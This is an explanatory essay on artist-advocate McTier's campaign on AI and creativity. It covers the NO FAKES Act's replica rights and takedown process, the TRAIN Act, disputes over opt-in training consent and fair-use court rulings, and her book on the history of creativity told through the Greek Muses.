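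Coons told the 2024 hearing that the sponsors had held dozens of meetings about the draft and received hundreds of suggested changes. The campaign may have contributed some of them, but neither its 2025 release nor the sponsors' 2026 announcement credits McTier with any particular change.

### What a person could do under the bill

Blackburn's office gives the example of a high school principal in Baltimore. Police arrested the school's athletic director, who the office says used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as introduced in May 2026, would give the principal a property right over digital replicas of his or her voice and appearance.

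The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic imitation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It covers performances that never happened and real ones that someone has fundamentally altered. It doesn't cover a human impressionist, or a song that copies a singer's style without reproducing the voice. According to WWSG, McTier warns that AI can mimic an artist's "voice, likeness, and style", but the bill addresses only voice and likeness.

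The principal could sue anyone who published the recording knowing it was an unauthorised replica. The bill also covers companies that offer a tool designed mainly to clone specific people without permission, but not those that offer general-purpose AI tools. It targets distribution, so making a replica and keeping it private would not break this law.

A takedown notice would usually be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. The principal or a representative would send it to the website's appointed agent for notices. The site would have to remove the recording as soon as feasible and tell both the principal and the uploader. Sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the recording's digital fingerprint. The bill allows sites to use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, as the fingerprint. Even a slight change to the file produces a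 different hash, so an edited copy might need a new notice unless the site chose a method that could still recognize it.

The uploader could then object by sending a counter-notice. According to CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill, the site would forward the counter-notice to the principal and restore the recording within 14 days. If the principal went to court, the site would have to remove the recording again. An uploader who knowingly made a materially false objection would owe at least $25,000.

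According to CMS, a violation would cost an individual $5,000 per work and a company $25,000. An online service could owe $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per replica. CMS calls these sums fines, but the bill makes them payable in a civil lawsuit.

The bill contains several exceptions for speech:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage may use a replica that is relevant to the story.
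- Documentaries and biographical works may use one, even with some fiction, unless it gives the false impression that the person really took part.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody may use replicas, as long as the use is consistent with the public interest.
- A fleeting or negligible use is also exempt.

None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

### Licences and the labels

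The bill allows people to license replicas of themselves. FKA twigs told the 2024 hearing that she had made a deepfake of herself that could speak many languages in her voice. She objected to other people doing this without her consent.

Living people could not sell the right, but they could license it, even exclusively, for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses in reasonable detail. A child's licence could last up to five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they kept using the person's voice or image publicly.

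These rules protect artists from signing away their voices for life. Kyncl had asked at the hearing for a right that people could license on "free-market terms", and the ten-year cap restricts that freedom in the artist's favour. But a union contract that deals with replicas can replace the limits, and a recording made under a licence can stay in use after the licence expires. A label with an exclusive licence would also count as a holder of the right. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill, like Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, contains a provision meant to protect labels that have contracts with recording artists. The bill therefore offers something to both performers and labels, and both support it.

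### The free-speech objection

Critics worry most about how websites would respond to takedown notices. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content. The bill's exception for satire protects satirists in court, but a platform that receives a complaint about a satirical video has to decide what to do long before a case gets there. Removing the video costs the platform little, while leaving it up risks a large payment if a court later decides that the exception doesn't apply.

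The sponsors responded mainly by adding the counter-notice in 2026, along with an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The counter-notice gives a wrongly accused uploader a way to get a video restored. It helps less near an election, when 14 days is a long time, and the $25,000 penalty could deter uploaders unsure of what counts as parody. NetChoice called the system unworkable. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, joined a letter urging the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as it stood.

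Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the law should protect videos like those of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles and posted AI-generated videos of himself as Batman and Luke Skywalker. As CMS describes them, it already would, since Pratt doesn't need anyone else's permission to use his own likeness. A better test would be a video of a rival candidate saying things the rival never said. The rival could send a notice, and the platform would have to judge whether the video was satire or a fake meant to deceive.

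Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said the revised bill had improved substantially but still needed work on the duties it places on music streaming services, video games and platforms of different sizes. Spotify supported a federal standard on voices but also said there was more to do.

### Stalled in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026. The sponsors' announcement, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), called the decision unanimous. The committee used a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, and Cruz, Padilla and two other senators raised concerns. The committee also replaced the May text with an amended version, so some details may have changed. According to Roll Call, one amendment limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble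 someone who isn't famous.

On 30 September Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, says Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but still had concerns about satire and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the bill. Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

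The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Cruz's objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still debate the bill and hold an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. By CMS's count, this is the fourth version in about three years, and if it lapses the sponsors would have to introduce a fifth.

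### The fight over training data

The bill's supporters include companies that disagree about much else. OpenAI, YouTube, Disney and the film studios' trade association endorsed the 2026 version alongside SAG-AFTRA and the three largest record companies. One likely reason is that the bill doesn't regulate AI training, so AI developers can support it without conceding that they need permission to train on other people's work. David Israelite, head of the music publishers' association, welcomed the bill but said artists also need protection against unlicensed training.

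The campaign took up that issue in 2026 with "Stealing Isn't Innovation". WWSG describes it as an effort to teach the public how developers train AI models on unlicensed works, and says McTier discussed it in an interview about AI regulation. The interview makes her one of its public voices but doesn't show that she devised it. The slogan presents a disputed legal question as settled, since training without a licence is "stealing" only if the law requires one.

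The TRAIN Act, which WWSG names as the other bill gaining support from both parties, deals with disclosure and would leave that question open. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on their work could ask a federal court's clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of the works it used or records identifying them. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work, unless the developer proved otherwise.

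Blackburn and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, promoted both bills at a meeting with artists in April 2026. Welch said the TRAIN Act would "give power back to creators" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*). Artists who suspect that a developer has used their work often can't find out now without suing. The subpoena would give them evidence, but they would still have to persuade a court that the developer needed their permission.

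## Her case about AI and human creativity

McTier had advised the campaign for three years when her second book came out in August 2026. "For me, it all boils down to maximizing choice," she told the podcast host Rachel Feltman in Scientific American's *How the history of human creativity can help us navigate the age*. In her view, artists should decide whether a developer trains a model on their work, and audiences should decide whether to read or watch something made with AI. This doesn't commit her to opposing AI, since an illustrator who licenses a whole portfolio to a developer exercises that choice as fully as one who refuses.

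### From choice to the three Cs

Csathy's notes to a podcast interview with McTier, *AI Regulation Isn't Dead In D.C. (But It's Damn Close)*, list consent, compensation and credit as requirements for ethical AI. Consent is the artist's choice whether to allow training on their work. Compensation follows less directly from that choice, since an artist can agree to training for nothing, but the power to refuse lets an artist name a price. Credit requires a record of whose work a developer used, and without that record artists can't tell whether anyone has respected their refusal.

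McTier told Feltman that people should know when something is made with AI and what type of art trained the model. Her first request goes further than the campaign's principles, which ask for labels only on purely AI-made content. Someone who wants to avoid AI would also want to know about a film with AI-generated backgrounds. But a label covering every use of AI might appear on so many works that it no longer helped audiences choose. Knowing the type of art used in training is more useful to audiences than to artists. A painter needs to know whether a developer used her own paintings, which is the problem the TRAIN Act addresses.

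### Opt-in and opt-out

In 2023 the campaign wanted an opt-in system, according to TheWrap. Developers could then train on a work only if its owner agreed, whereas an opt-out system would let them train unless the owner objected. The campaign's third principle, which Fair Trade Music International reproduces, also amounts to opt-in because it requires "authorization and free market licensing from all rightsholders".

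The campaign's 2026 demands are less clear. *Stealing Isn't Innovation*, a page from the New York musicians' union Local 802 AFM, calls for licensing but adds that creators must "retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether". Here "opt out" probably means refusing to license at all, because the same passage says that licensing rules out any use the licence doesn't authorise. The wording is still risky because, on its own, it sounds like a retreat, and a government could adopt an opt-out system and say it had met the demand.

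The difference matters because most people never change a default. The campaign signed a statement against unlicensed training organised by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who used to run the audio division of the AI company Stability AI. He has run opt-out schemes himself and said that even with the best of them, most eligible people miss the chance to opt out because they never hear about the scheme or miss the email, according to The Art Newspaper. The UK government was considering an opt-out system at the time.

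Opt-in has a problem too. McTier says the artist should choose, but copyright gives that choice to the copyright owner, which in music is often the label. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid, and the Rights*, a November 2026 blog post, raises the same problem about film studios.

Critics of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" also argue that only large rightsholders and technology companies can afford to negotiate licences, so independent artists would gain little. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) replies that without a licensing requirement those artists would have no control and nothing to bargain with. That is a good reason to think a requirement is better than none, but it doesn't show that independent artists would earn much from it. Their earnings probably depend on whether they can license as a group.

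Creative workers outside the campaign also make the complaint behind the three Cs. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 creative workers in visual art and design, writing and programming, and describe AI training without consent, credit or compensation as a common theme in creative workers' accounts of harm. Twenty interviews are too few to show how many people share the complaint.

### Is training fair use?

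Developers answer that they don't need permission. US copyright law allows some unauthorised copying as fair use. The main questions in the AI cases are whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original. If training is fair use, an artist's refusal has no legal force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also argues on principle that training is learning from existing works, and that letting rightsholders restrict anyone's learning endangers free expression.

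The first major rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, and they conflicted. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude model was fair and "spectacularly" transformative. The authors argued that AI would cause an explosion of competing works, but according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, he held that copyright law doesn't recognise this kind of harm. He refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had taken from pirate websites, and the company later settled with authors for $1.5 billion. Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, called it the largest known copyright payout in US history.

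The ruling behind the settlement was close to a defeat for consent, even though the settlement itself looks like a victory for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Courts Issue First Key Rulings on Fair Use Defense* summarises the ruling as finding that training on legally acquired books was fair use. On that reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of a novel and train on it even if the novelist objected.

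In Kadrey v. Meta, decided the same week, the judge gave much more weight to market dilution, the risk that a model will flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Meta still won because the authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use", except in this case because of "poor lawyering".

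The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to take up the question, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which it decided on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool using headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the points in a court's opinion. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court held the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that training on them to build a rival product was "minimally transformative at best".

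In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to the whole generative AI industry. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool answered the same questions as Westlaw for the same customers. The ruling will probably help artists most when a product competes directly with the works that trained it, as a song generator might, and it applies less clearly to a general chatbot.

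Not all authors welcome the decision, either. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

More rulings are on the way. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, March 2026) listed a July hearing in music publishers' case against Anthropic and a November deadline for the last written arguments in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI.

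If developers win in court on fair use, the campaign's current principles won't be enough. The fourth principle opposes new copyright exemptions for AI, and the RIAA's version adds that AI must comply with existing law. Because fair use is already part of that law, the campaign would have to ask Congress to narrow it, which is harder than asking Congress to leave copyright alone. McTier could still say that artists ought to have the choice, since a court decides only whether the law gives it to them.

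### Process and "creative atrophy"

McTier's other main argument could serve as a reply to the EFF's comparison with human learning. On SAG-AFTRA's podcast in 2024, she said that society values art as a way of working through a person's lived experience. To her, that makes art "more about the process than the outcome", while generative AI puts the outcome first. AI has no lived experience to work through, she argued, so it "just can't do that".

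This claim is about what makes art valuable, so better AI output wouldn't refute it. Even if a model wrote a song that listeners couldn't tell from a human one, McTier could still say that nobody had worked through anything to make it. Her argument is weaker as an account of what audiences get from art. She told TheWrap in 2023 that art entertains people, motivates them and "heals our wounds", and a listener may get at least some of that from a song without knowing how it was made.

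Artists who use AI say that they have a process too. In Creative Commons' open letter *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), they object to the idea that they merely type prompts. They describe years of practice with these tools and say AI opens art to people without money, able bodies or the right connections. They also write that AI inherently lacks "essential human dimensions", so they accept much of McTier's premise but think a person can supply what the software is missing. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution* (2026), Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues interviewed artists who were working with AI well before the current chatbots, which makes it hard to dismiss the practice as a shortcut.

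Her argument is therefore stronger against a picture generated from one line of text than against a year-long project in which an artist makes, rejects and reworks thousands of images. Under the campaign's first principle, technology can be a means of expression, which allows for projects of that kind.

A harder disagreement is about the effort AI removes. In Southbank Centre's *Is AI killing creativity*, Razik Darji praises AI for "shrinking the gap between having an idea and being able to make it", though he also wants consent, attribution and compensation for the artists behind it. For Darji, the gap is mostly a lack of money and contacts. McTier thinks some of the most valuable work happens between the idea and the finished piece. According to Csathy, she warns that relying too much on AI risks "creative atrophy" by removing the struggle of expression. Both could be right, since a film-maker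 who can't afford a crew loses little by skipping the fundraising but may lose a lot by not writing the script themselves.

"Creative atrophy" comes from Csathy's summary, so the phrase may not be McTier's own. Researchers could test this prediction, unlike her claim about value. They could randomly assign people to create with or without AI for several months, then have everyone work unaided and ask judges who don't know who used AI to compare the results. Csathy's summary includes no such evidence. Interviews with established AI artists can't show whether AI causes atrophy, because people whose skills or interest faded are less likely to be among them.

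McTier also counts science as creative, but her argument about process is harder to apply there. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that an AI system had proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing theory that bears his name. This challenges her statement for "Stealing Isn't Innovation" that "real innovation comes from the human motivation to change our lives", although people still chose the problem. It doesn't affect her claim about lived experience in art. But a proof is valuable whoever finds it, so "process over outcome" can't describe everything she calls creative.

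### The Muses' history of creativity

*Mothers of Invention* (McTier, 2026) tells the history of creativity through the nine Greek Muses. Clio, the Muse of history, narrates it, as the galaxy narrated McTier's first book. The book covers eight inventions, which McTier matched to the Muses' interests: the telescope, spandex, jazz, electricity, flight, birth control, the internet and the media industry. Terpsichore, the Muse of dance, pushes humans towards spandex because she wants clothes that move with her. McTier makes Polymnia, the Muse of sacred poetry, hungry for power, and Polymnia helps humans harness electricity because she wants to overthrow Zeus.

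McTier told Feltman that ideas of who counts as creative have widened. In her account, the Greeks had no word for "create" and counted only poetry as making. They thought people discovered everything else or received it from a guiding spirit. The Romans added drawing and painting, and the modern idea covers almost anything.

McTier's broad outline is reasonable, but her account of the Greeks is too simple. The Greek word *poiesis* meant making in general as well as poetry. Greek poets called on the Muses for help, and four of the nine Muses belong to poetry, as McTier herself points out. Poetry was therefore one of the arts the Greeks most readily credited to an outside spirit.

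McTier thinks people now care more about the artist than the art. They want an actor they love or a voice they know, and pay less attention to the story or the lyrics. She calls this the "age of personality" or "age of celebrity", and traces its origins in the book's chapter on the media industry. She also dislikes reboots, and resents influencers getting more credibility than people who have spent their lives on a subject. Kirkus Reviews (2026) lists AI beside racism, sexism and capitalism among the book's threats to creativity.

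McTier proposes returning to an older meaning of "genius", which was a spirit that a person had rather than a kind of person. Artists would still have to learn their field and practise, but they would no longer be solely responsible for the result, and audiences could stop idolising them. "I love Beyoncé's music. I do not have to love Beyoncé," she told Feltman.

Early reviews were favourable. Kirkus called the book "clever, quirky" and an "impassioned case for nurturing originality", but wrongly described it as McTier's debut. Her publisher quotes a starred review from Publishers Weekly that calls it "entertaining and wholly original". Both reviews are short trade notices, and neither the Kirkus review nor the quoted line evaluates the book's historical claims or its argument about celebrity. The other praise on the publisher's page comes from promotional endorsements.

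### Can a Muse share the credit?

The book's proposal is in some tension with the campaign. Kirkus doesn't raise the problem and McTier didn't discuss it with Feltman, so this is an analysis of her two positions, not a reported dispute. If a song comes partly from a visiting spirit, or from the many people whose ideas led to it, it is less clear why one artist should control it and collect the fee. A developer could also argue that if inspiration can come from outside the artist, an artist who uses AI might call the software a muse.

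McTier has a good answer on credit and pay. Even in her version of the Muse, the artist does the work and spends years learning a craft. In her statement for the campaign, she accuses AI companies of exploiting artists' "practiced craft". People can deserve payment for their labour without being the sole source of their ideas. She also noted on SAG-AFTRA's podcast that copyright has assigned ownership to individual artists only since the 1700s, so she can defend ownership as a useful modern arrangement without claiming that creativity has always belonged to individuals.

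Control of one's likeness is harder to reconcile with McTier's book. The NO FAKES Act's protection against impersonation is compatible with it, because the bill would protect a school principal as well as a star, and people can object to a fake of Beyoncé's voice without revering her. But the bill would also let people license their voice and image, and those licences would be worth most to the celebrities whose familiar voices McTier thinks audiences already value too much.

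The laws McTier described to Feltman cover training, transparency and digital replicas, but they would not address much of the book's complaint about culture. A studio could get every consent, label every AI-made scene and still release another reboot. Copyright may even encourage reboots, since the studio's exclusive rights stop competitors from using a character audiences already know.
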